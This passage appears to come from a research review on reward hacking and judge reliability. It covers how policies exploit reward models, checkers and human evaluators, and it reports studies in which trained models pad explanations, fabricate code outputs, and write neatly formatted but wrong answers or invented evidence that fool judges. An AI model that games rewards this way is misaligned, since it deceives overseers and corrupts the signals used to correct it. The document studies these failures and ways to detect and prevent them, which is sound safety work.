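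Exploitation also makes errors easier to notice. When training rewards an exploit, the exploit becomes common in the policy's outputs, so a small sample is likely to include it. The chance that a random sample of 30 outputs misses it is about 0.1% if it appears in 20% of outputs, and 74% if it appears in 1%. Regular checks of this size would catch the errors that affect training most, provided the people checking recognize them, but a rare and harmful exploit could last for several rounds.

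*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* supports using fresh data. Models write differently, so comparisons between outputs of a closely related model give better guidance in the areas where optimization takes place. Technical reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several stages of training, which fits this account, but developers have published little on how much the fresh data matters.

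### The dispute over sample efficiency

A commenter on FAR.AI's post developed the point about correction into a general objection, arguing that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model. Any particular reward model will have exploitable errors, but developers don't have to optimize against it without limit. They can optimize a little, collect human labels on the new outputs, update the reward model and repeat. Each round brings the policy somewhat closer to what people want.

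A fragile reward model allows less optimization per round, so developers need labels more often. The commenter concluded that poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency, meaning less improvement per human label. Sample efficiency already seemed adequate to the commenter and appeared to be getting better as models grew, and companies had commercial reasons to keep improving it. A policy that exploited its reward model would mostly just be less useful, and developers would encounter the problem early because even weak models can find such exploits. The commenter thought the same reasoning applied to debate and other forms of scalable oversight. The argument holds only if the policy cannot fool the people giving feedback, and the commenter regarded preventing that as a separate problem.

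Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the post, agreed with much of this for the simple case in which people judge the current policy's outputs and the cycle repeats. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next without settling, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. With enough human data, the method would probably work. His main reply was that "enough" might be an enormous amount, because the number of labels needed could grow exponentially with the task's difficulty when it ought to grow linearly.

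Suppose a reward model overrates 20 stylistic tricks, and an output may contain any combination of them. The model needs about 20 corrections if each one teaches it that a trick is worthless wherever it occurs, but about a million if every combination needs its own correction. Gleave pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had made models harder to attack without making them secure, and saw no reason to expect the accidental version in this cycle to do better.

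The commenter replied that the comparison sets too high a standard. The reward model needs to be right on average about the actual policy's outputs, whereas an attacked classifier has to withstand the worst case. Gleave accepted the lower standard but thought current reward models fell short of even that.

They also disagreed about how much to infer from the past success of human feedback. Gleave argued that people mostly see the tasks on which feedback has worked, and that those may be tasks the original language model already represented well, so feedback only had to bring out an existing ability. Teaching a model to do something better than any human would take much longer training, and developers might not be able to collect labels fast enough to stop it from exploiting the reward model. The commenter thought developers could avoid this by continuing to collect labels during training.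 Gleave expected them to do so, but not quickly enough or in large enough amounts.

Scalable oversight is a harder case for the commenter's argument, because it is meant for outputs that people can't judge unaided. If nobody can tell that an output is an exploit, nobody can supply the label that would correct the judge. As a possible solution, Gleave suggested that a judge might learn to answer "I don't know" on suspicious outputs, which the oversight procedure could then scrutinize more closely. Detecting adversarial inputs is an unsolved problem, but Gleave thought it was probably easier than judging all of them correctly.

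Gleave and the commenter also disagreed about whether temporary exploitation leaves lasting damage. Gleave worried that if training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might remove the behaviour or might only teach the policy to hide it better. The commenter doubted that occasional practice at exploiting a reward model would much affect how a policy behaves elsewhere. Gleave chose lasting damage as the central worry in one reply but wrote in another that it could go either way.

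Gleave proposed a procedure that would avoid the risk. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, collect human feedback on its outputs and use that feedback to correct the reward model. They would then discard the policy and train the earlier version against the corrected reward model, repeating the cycle until people approved of the result. The policy they kept would never have learned from the faulty rewards. This would need many more labels than the usual method, and Gleave suggested using the number of extra labels to measure how serious the lack of robustness is. The commenter could see no important safety benefit in robustness beyond sample efficiency.

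The commenter also noted that developers don't need a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, then a new method, trains the policy directly on human comparisons. Gleave suspected that this hides the problem without removing it, because the method starts from the same objective, a learned reward with a penalty on KL divergence.

The commenter's case is convincing where people can recognize a bad output and developers keep asking them to. It is much weaker where models supply the feedback, because a second model may share the first one's errors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so it is hard to establish how often models supply the feedback in practice.

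### Where the two views part

Both sides agree that learned judges have errors. They give different answers to these questions:

- When optimization raises a judge's scores, how much of the rise would gold labels confirm as real improvement?
- Do a judge's errors lie mainly in text that a policy practically never writes, or are there many among fluent and plausible answers?
- Can training reach the serious errors through small steps that each raise the score, using only the judge's verdicts?
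- As models improve, do judges lose exploitable errors faster than policies get better at finding them?
- How many trusted labels does it take to keep a judge accurate while the policy changes, and who can supply them when the outputs are too difficult for people to check?

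## Whether optimization finds better answers or more convincing errors

Optimizing against a judge can change which verdict is correct, so a developer needs gold labels for both the starting output and each new one to tell improvement from error.

### Adversarial accuracy for a judge

Let J(x, o) be 1 if the judge accepts output o for prompt x and 0 if it rejects it. Let g(x, o) be the gold label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The closest counterpart to a classifier's adversarial accuracy is the share of prompts for which

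J(x, o) = g(x, o) for every output o in S(x),

where S(x) is the set of outputs that the search may produce. The threat model has to specify S(x), much as it specifies a perturbation bound for images. If S(x) contains every possible text of 500 tokens, almost any judge will probably score zero, which reveals little about the outputs of a real policy. A more useful version takes one particular search, such as best-of-1,000 or a given training run, and asks how often the judge is right about the outputs that come out of it. As with classifiers, a better search could lower the figure.

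Even this version mixes up the quality of the judge with the quality of the policy. A judge that accepts everything is always right about a policy that never makes mistakes. The false-positive rate avoids this problem because it is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. A developer can measure it on outputs from the starting policy and again on optimized outputs, using the same acceptance threshold both times, since lowering the threshold would raise the rate without any search.

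*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates by running it on a small set of outputs with gold labels. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The false-negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR. If a policy has accuracy p, the judge accepts a share p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR of its outputs. Subtracting p gives

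judge–truth gap = (1 − p) × FPR − p × FNR.

The two kinds of error offset each other, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the judge is accurate. If half of the outputs are correct and both error rates are 20%, the gap is zero even though one verdict in five is wrong. The gap can also shrink as the policy improves, while the judge gets worse. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 90% while the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 50% and the false-negative rate stays at 5%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to half a point, although the judge now accepts half of all wrong outputs.

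### Selection and search

Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 190 of the 200 right ones and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right.

A developer can exploit this by drawing several answers and submitting one at random from those the judge accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved an exact formula for how often the submitted answer is right after N independent draws:

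success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a is the share of answers that are both right and accepted, 0.19 in the example, and s is the share accepted, 0.23. The success rate is 19% with one draw, 54% with four and 81% with sixteen. It cannot exceed a/s, or 83%, because more draws raise the chance that the judge accepts an answer but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

Suppose that training against the judge teaches the policy to present wrong answers in a form the judge accepts. The false-positive rate rises to 90%, while the policy is still right 20% of the time. The judge accepts 190 right answers and 720 wrong ones, so only 21% of accepted answers are right. Sixteen draws now give 21% success, barely above the 20% from picking an answer at random. The judge–truth gap has grown from 3 points to 71. A developer who looks only at the acceptance rate will see it rise from 23%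 to 91% and may mistake this for progress.

Selection therefore helps as long as the judge's error rates stay fixed, but a search that raises the false-positive rate can erase the entire benefit. The judge in the example had 95% clean accuracy before training, which is compatible with either outcome.

Best-of-n has some of both effects. It picks from the top of the judge's score range, where errors may be more or less common than elsewhere. Iyengar showed that success approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest scores. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score from a group of weaker judges and reward models gave 86–93% success, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that a language-model judge accepted. On difficult science questions, however, picking the answer with the highest combined score gave about 43%,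 less than the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

Earlier experiments found that a single run can shift from finding better answers to finding more convincing errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set-up, introduced by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human raters and supplies the training data for a smaller one. When a policy is optimized against the smaller model, its score from the gold model rises at first but then often falls, even as its score from the smaller model keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

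### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Much of the newer evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each output. The checker may be a set of software tests, a language-model judge, or a program that compares answers with a known solution. The training algorithm typically samples several outputs for the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

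If a checker's errors are random, correct outputs receive an average reward equal to the true-positive rate (TPR), and wrong outputs receive one equal to the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference, TPR − FPR, is the strength of the training signal. With a 20% rate for each kind of error, it is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. The policy can't write outputs that attract more errors, and correct outputs still receive more reward on average, so it should learn the same thing more slowly.

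In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) contrast these random errors with systematic ones, which depend on properties of the prompt or the output. A policy can learn to produce or avoid them, so the checker's error rates can change during training. To measure this, they trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted errors in an exact checker and kept an intact copy to supply gold labels. With the intact checker as the reward, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

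Moderate random errors in the checker delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had similar results. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

False positives did lasting damage when the policy could trigger them. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 of the 500 training steps. Almost every output then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

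In other runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that final accuracy was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for the intact checker. With "Certainly", the policy still worked through the sum properly, but with "python" it wrote some code and made up the result of running it. Egashira and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether it tends to accompany right or wrong answers.

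One of their comparisons shows why a single error rate is not enough to judge a checker. They took the checker that accepted nearly right answers and halved its accepted range, keeping only the part above the true answer or only the part below it. The new checker made strictly fewer errors at the start but trained worse policies, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern across 58 studies published up to September 2026. They recorded what kind of errors each checker made, whether the policy could exploit them and how training turned out. In one study, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, training against a judge that accepted stock opening phrases produced a policy that answered with only the words "Thought Process:" 94%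 of the time.

False positives don't always become more common during training, even when they come from a real checker rather than a planted error. In a study of programming tasks, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training score by about 8 points. But the share of wrong programs accepted didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed. A positive judge–truth gap therefore doesn't always mean that the policy has learned to exploit the judge's errors.

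Random errors are usually mild, but there are exceptions. One Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although at the resulting signal strength of 0.4 the errors should have only slowed learning. In another study, random errors led to losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, partly because of the study's training settings. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

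### Training against an exact oracle

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) applied the same approach to written explanations, which are usually hard to grade objectively. The task uses access-control policies, lists of rules that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features are needed to explain each decision. The language model has to explain a decision by citing features, and its true score is high if it cites all the relevant ones and no others.

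They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using either the exact score or one of several degraded versions as the reward. The exact program scored every output in every run. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on 96 test cases from access policies not used in training.

| Reward during training | True score afterwards (one figure per run) |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
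| Are the cited features enough to fix the decision? | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Does the explanation include the features that matter? | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 0.714 |
| Exact score, with 5% of features misread at random | 0.821 |
| Exact score, with 15% misread | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score, with 30% misread | 0.641 |
| Language-model judge identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The second row shows a policy exploiting its reward. Citing extra features carries no penalty if the only test is whether the cited features are enough, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

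The first padded policy scored only 0.064 below the starting model, but about 0.20 below the average of the control runs, which were trained on the exact score. Most of that 0.20 gap was therefore improvement that the faulty reward prevented.

Randomly misreading each feature 15% of the time harmed the true score about as much as the exploitable reward did. With ten features, that error rate affects about 80% of explanations, which helps explain the harm. Random errors therefore don't always just delay optimization. But the noisy reward ended about 0.15 below the true score, so a developer would have noticed a poor result, whereas the exploitable reward looked excellent.

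The language-model judge did no measurable harm in the one training run that used it. Before training, it gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.884, compared with a true average of 0.731, but it mostly ranked them in the right order. Training compares outputs with one another, so overrating all of them by a similar amount has little effect.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each reward before training by measuring its selection error, or how often it preferred the worse of two explanations. The error was 0.208 for the reward that led to padding and 0.504, no better than chance, for the one that checked only the decision. Three measures together fitted the damage in the first set of runs well: selection error, whether a reward tended to overrate or underrate explanations, and how often all the outputs in a group got the same reward. This combination is a better predictor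 than a single accuracy figure, but the test explanations included deliberately padded ones, and researchers can't include an exploit they haven't thought of.

They then repeated the experiment with different software, different hardware and a second model. The reward that led to padding lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven. But the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The results therefore establish the direction of the effect much better than its size.

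### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers often compare reward models by their accuracy on a public benchmark of good and bad answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the policies trained with them. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, investigated why, using 14 reward models and mathematics problems with known answers. They had each reward model choose among up to 1,024 answers per problem and tracked the reward and the true accuracy as the number of answers grew. To describe these results they fitted curves of a form that Gao and colleagues had introduced:

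reward = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With positive α and β, such a curve rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Two reward models can start out equally useful, with the same α, and still differ in β, which determines how soon further optimization becomes harmful. One accuracy figure can't capture both.

The study measured overoptimization as the area between the reward model's curve and the true curve, divided by the area under the true curve. It then tested how well 16 benchmark designs predicted this measure. A common design, which pairs a human-written correct solution with a wrong one from an early version of GPT-4, explained only 1–3% of the variation between reward models. The best design explained 84–94%. It used three correct and three wrong answers from many different models, and a reward model passed only if it scored every correct answer above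 every wrong one.

The common design did badly partly because human solutions are short, averaging 219 tokens compared with 407 after GPT-4o rewrote them step by step. A reward model could therefore pass by scoring shorter answers higher, without identifying correct ones.

Much of the weak correlation may come from poor benchmarks rather than from anything adversarial. But even the designs that best predicted overoptimization in best-of-n were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. None of them contained outputs optimized against the reward model being tested, so they could miss errors that only optimization makes common. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) likewise reported that progress in evaluating reward models had not been matched by the models' usefulness in practice.

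### Searched outputs and unfamiliar ones

A judge's false-positive rate can also rise during training without any search for its errors, because the outputs become unfamiliar or their mistakes become harder to spot. Iyengar found that software tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Neither model had trained against those tests, so the most likely explanation is that a strong model's incorrect programs are closer to correct.

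Reward models showed a similar effect at first. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 accepted more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and only 9 of the 19 still accepted more wrong answers from the stronger one. The reward models had been giving the stronger model higher scores on both correct and wrong answers. A developer who sees more false positives should therefore check whether the judge now scores correct outputs higher too.

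The March 2026 study *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that judges can do badly even before optimization has had much effect. It tested four judges that decide whether a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request is harmful. The replies came from several methods of getting chatbots to comply, and people labelled 6,642 of them. The judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing, sometimes even for replies to unaltered requests. As optimization continued, accuracy fluctuated or stayed flat, and the replies didn't become consistently more harmful.

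This is evidence that unfamiliar outputs can explain poor accuracy without adversarial search, but only weak evidence that search is harmless, because only some of the methods used a judge's feedback. The low accuracies are also partly due to how the researchers chose the replies. People labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful, and the main comparison used equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless ones. A judge that always agreed with that other judge would score 50% on this set, even if both did well on ordinary replies.

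Two controls can distinguish errors the judge makes because optimization searched for them from errors it makes because the outputs are unfamiliar. One is to test the judge on equally unusual outputs that nobody selected for a high score, such as answers of similar length and style from other models. Outputs optimized against another judge are less suitable, because the two judges may share errors. The other control is to repeat the training run with the gold label as the reward and then test the judge on the resulting policy's outputs.

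Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 5% for the starting policy, 30% after training on gold labels, and 90% after training on the judge's verdicts. About 25 points of the increase would come from changes that training causes anyway, and about 60 from optimization against this particular judge. If the rate were 90% for both trained policies, the judge would still be unreliable, but adversarial examples would be the wrong explanation.

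### A measurement that would settle the question

Most published error rates for checkers come from fixed collections of outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Egashira and colleagues did this throughout training, but with errors they had planted. A decisive test would need a judge with natural errors and a task with gold labels that the judge cannot see.

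Researchers would train several policies from the same starting point, some on the judge's verdicts and some on gold labels. At regular intervals, they would take a random sample of each policy's outputs, including rejected ones, and compare the judge's verdicts with the gold labels. They would report the policy's accuracy and both of the judge's error rates, first with the threshold fixed and then with it adjusted to accept the same share of correct outputs. Comparing policies at a similar KL divergence from the starting policy would help ensure that they had moved about equally far from it. The sample of unusual but unsearched outputs would be a further check.

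If the false-positive rate rose much more in the policies trained on the judge's verdicts than in the other group, the comparison with adversarial examples would hold for that judge and that amount of training. If it rose equally in both groups, the cause would be that the outputs were unfamiliar or more difficult to judge. If it hardly rose in either, the policy would have been unable to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

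Labelling takes the most effort. Estimating a false-positive rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 400 wrong outputs. Finding that many means collecting gold labels for 500 outputs if the policy is right 20% of the time, and for about 4,000 if it is right 90% of the time.

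## Whether requiring meaningful outputs removes the failures

Critics of the comparison with classifiers expect a judge's worst errors to occur on text that nobody would write. If they are right, developers could avoid most of those errors by requiring a policy's outputs to make sense. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on images, short texts, programs and answers to mathematics problems.

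Requiring meaningful outputs is a weaker constraint for judges than for classifiers. An attack on a text classifier is supposed to preserve the meaning of the original text, which normally keeps the correct label the same. A policy's output only has to mean something, so it can meet the requirement and still be wrong, as "Seven eights are fifty-four" does.

### Recognizable images that divide robust classifiers

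An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling the photographs it was trained on. Searching over those numbers instead of pixels mostly produces pictures with object-like shapes, even without a perturbation bound. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test adversarially trained classifiers. Earlier searches had changed pixels directly. When both classifiers were robust, people often couldn't recognize the resulting images.

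The researchers took four robust classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and formed all six possible pairs. For each pair they looked for images that the first classifier would confidently put in one category, such as "lion", and the second in another, such as "race car". The search varied 130 numbers: 128 inputs to the generator and two that controlled the mix of the two categories. It looked for an image x that minimizes

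−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first classifier gives to category A, and f₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to category B. The sum is close to zero only if both classifiers are confident in their different answers.

The search used no gradients. It tried 22 sets of numbers at a time, shifted towards those that did best, and stopped after at most 500 rounds, so a single run tested no more than 11,000 images. Even this modest search almost always succeeded, with eight runs for each combination of classifiers and categories producing 991 of the 1,008 images the researchers wanted. Extra runs produced the rest.

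Sixty participants then chose between the two categories, and each image received ten judgments. Participants mostly agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other nine people who judged an image predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. On the images designed to make the four classifiers disagree, the classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

The experiment's design fixed the average of those last figures at 50%, so their closeness to chance doesn't show that participants were guessing. The two classifiers in a pair give opposite answers on every image, and participants had to choose one of the two answers, so exactly one classifier agrees with each choice. A single classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others did. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's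 predictions, that classifier agreed with them at least 85.5% of the time. The real result therefore indicates that none of the four classifiers was much closer to people than the others, but not how far from people they all were.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no part in making or selecting the images, provide a better measure. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, which is much more than chance but 14 points below the 81.3% rate at which participants agreed with one another. Among the 17, classifiers with higher adversarial accuracy did not reliably agree more with people. Adversarial training controls what a classifier does within a small distance of real photographs, and these images could be farther away.

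Some of the images were ambiguous, and participants saw no generated images made without a search, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point difference comes from the search and how much from the generator's odd-looking pictures. The search also used exact probabilities from both classifiers, which is more information than a judge's accept or reject verdict provides. But the result counts against the idea that a classifier's failures disappear once its inputs are recognizable. A language model that writes fluent text is also a generator, and best-of-n searches over its outputs.

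### Word changes that are supposed to keep the meaning

Attacks on text classifiers are less clear examples of failures on meaningful text than they first seemed, because the attacks may change the text's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, including Jin and colleagues' attack, which had fooled a classifier of film reviews. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". The average was 3.28 for Jin and colleagues' attack and 2.70 for the other. A grammar checker also found additional errors in 50% and 32% of the altered texts.

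In one film review, the attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic" with "sappy". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and most readers would probably do the same. This counted as a successful attack, although the new label was arguably correct.

Morris and colleagues then made the checks on Jin and colleagues' attack stricter. They required replacement words and whole sentences to be much more similar to the originals, using thresholds chosen with the help of human ratings, and they rejected any change that added a grammatical error. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Nearly all of the drop came from the similarity requirements. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than 2 points, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 53–87%.

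The remaining 5–15% is the success rate of one simple search within a narrow set of changes. The search may only swap close synonyms, and a strict similarity threshold rejects some changes that preserve the meaning along with those that alter it. The drop therefore doesn't show that the classifiers were right about nearly all texts with the same meaning as the originals.

Later studies confirmed that the checks had been too lenient. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reported that, for every attack it covered, people tended to disagree that the replacement words preserved the meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers, had high automatic scores for similarity of meaning, but people who scored its altered texts manually found that only 11% kept their meaning.

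*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the most detailed results, from a study in which 378 participants were shown texts produced by nine word-changing attacks on review classifiers. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered texts. They also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts.

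But the attacks differed a lot. Participants gave the original label to only 55.4% of the texts from the two worst attacks, which is close to guessing. For four of the nine, including Jin and colleagues' attack at 85.9%, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. An attack can apparently damage a review's wording and still leave its overall opinion clear. So some of the successes that Morris and colleagues' strict checks removed were probably real classifier errors.

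Language models can rewrite a whole text, which gives an attacker far more freedom than swapping words. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, found that a classifier of truthful and deceptive statements still failed often on complete rewrites whose meaning people had checked. They tested only one classifier, and it was only 78% accurate on unaltered statements. Still, the finding suggests that requiring attacks to preserve meaning removes many word-swapping attacks without making text classifiers robust.

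### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that optimized meaningless text can outscore good answers with a top-ranked reward model, while random text cannot. Developers could reject such text fairly easily, since people recognize it as gibberish, but wrong answers that seem correct are harder to deal with.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) produced such answers through self-play, in which a model trains on its own judgments of its work. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question, then scored each answer and its working without seeing the correct solution. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used Direct Preference Optimization to make the model more likely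 to write the accepted kind. A hidden program compared the final answers with the known solutions, but its results were not used in training.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers on the 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy averaged about 74 percentage points over three runs. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed around 90% and accuracy still didn't improve.

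The same model wrote and judged the answers, so acceptance might have risen only because training made the judge more lenient. Zhou checked this by showing the original judge wrong answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of 128 problems. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than before and no stranger. They were neatly set out but contained faulty arithmetic.

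Zhou also repeated the training with exact matches to the known solutions as the reward. This raised accuracy by about 3 points and changed the judge–truth gap by less than 1 point, whereas training on the judge's verdicts had raised acceptance by 14 points. The judge's errors therefore came from optimizing against it, not from this kind of training in general. But a gain of 3 points is small, so the control is weak evidence about how the judge would handle a policy that had learned much more from correct rewards.

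Other judges accepted many of the same mistakes, although the policy had never trained against them:

| Judge | False-positive rate before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

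The table shows one of three runs, the mildest for the three-family ensemble in the last row. Averaged over all three runs, that ensemble accepted 65% of wrong answers. Zhou attributes its failure to a shared blind spot: each judge scores how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that looks more plausible to one tends to look more plausible to all. The judges' errors did overlap, but most of the failure comes from each judge accepting so many wrong answers by itself. Three independent judges with the false-positive rates in the table would all accept a wrong answer 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the time. The overlap adds the other 8 points of the ensemble's rate in the table.

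Training directly against the ensemble raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, which was not in the ensemble, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### The conditions under which the gap appeared

Zhou deliberately prevented the policy from reasoning at length, so it had to return a final answer with a short account of its working. As a result, a model that can solve most of these problems got only 20% right, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When Zhou let policies reason first, their accuracy before self-play was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after self-play was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the policy was right 89% of the time, and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were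 correct.

These small gaps don't mean that the judge was reliable, because an accurate policy leaves little room for a gap. In the run that started from 84% accuracy, the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16, so the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers.

Self-play didn't always lead to exploitation either. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether a policy starts producing the more convincing errors seems to depend on chance.

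An experiment on programming problems suggests that these failures don't require suppressed reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned freely and wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and hidden tests determined which programs were correct. Zhou then used best-of-n with the same model as the judge. As n increased from 1 to 16, the judge–truth gap grew from 20 to 59 points, but the share of selected programs that passed the tests only rose from 27% to 29%. No training took place, so selection alone found wrong programs that the judge accepted. The pass rate probably rose so little because extra attempts at a problem beyond the policy's ability mostly add wrong programs.

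With the same set of programs, the gap depended heavily on the judge's instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B chose among 16 programs, the gap was −11 points with a strict prompt and +72 points with a lenient one. The programs were meaningful and of the same quality in both cases.

### Experiments with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program.

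Training led evaluators to approve more of the model's outputs, but hardly improved the outputs' accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model made for the story task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. A model rewarded for correctness misled people much less often.

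In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the stories at all, so they had almost no way to reward correct answers, though they could still reward persuasive arguments.

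Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment for the general reward model with complete stories, a newer policy and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they used the shortened stories in the newer set-up, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern.

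They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues' measurements are still evidence that an optimized policy can write wrong answers that people find more convincing, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce such a policy. In Zhou's main experiment, too, the policy could do little to increase its reward by being right more often. Convincing errors seem to be a greater danger when a task is too hard for the policy, or when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

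### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that the judge was much harder to fool when it had to solve the problem and write down its own answer before comparing that answer with the policy's. The judge accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

On the set of 128 problems, the false-positive rate was still 71.9% after self-play when the prompt only told the judge to work out the solution independently and reject when uncertain. Making the judge write down its answer first reduced the rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. On the full test set, Zhou hid the policy's answer while the judge worked. The false-positive rate was again about 1%, and the judge accepted 97% of correct answers.

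A bound explains why this works. Let v be the judge's accuracy when it solves the problems that the policy got wrong. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − v.

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, which limits its false-positive rate to about 7% if it works independently. The measured rate was lower because two wrong solutions usually give different numbers. The judge with the careful prompt had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, so the policy's answer must have influenced it.

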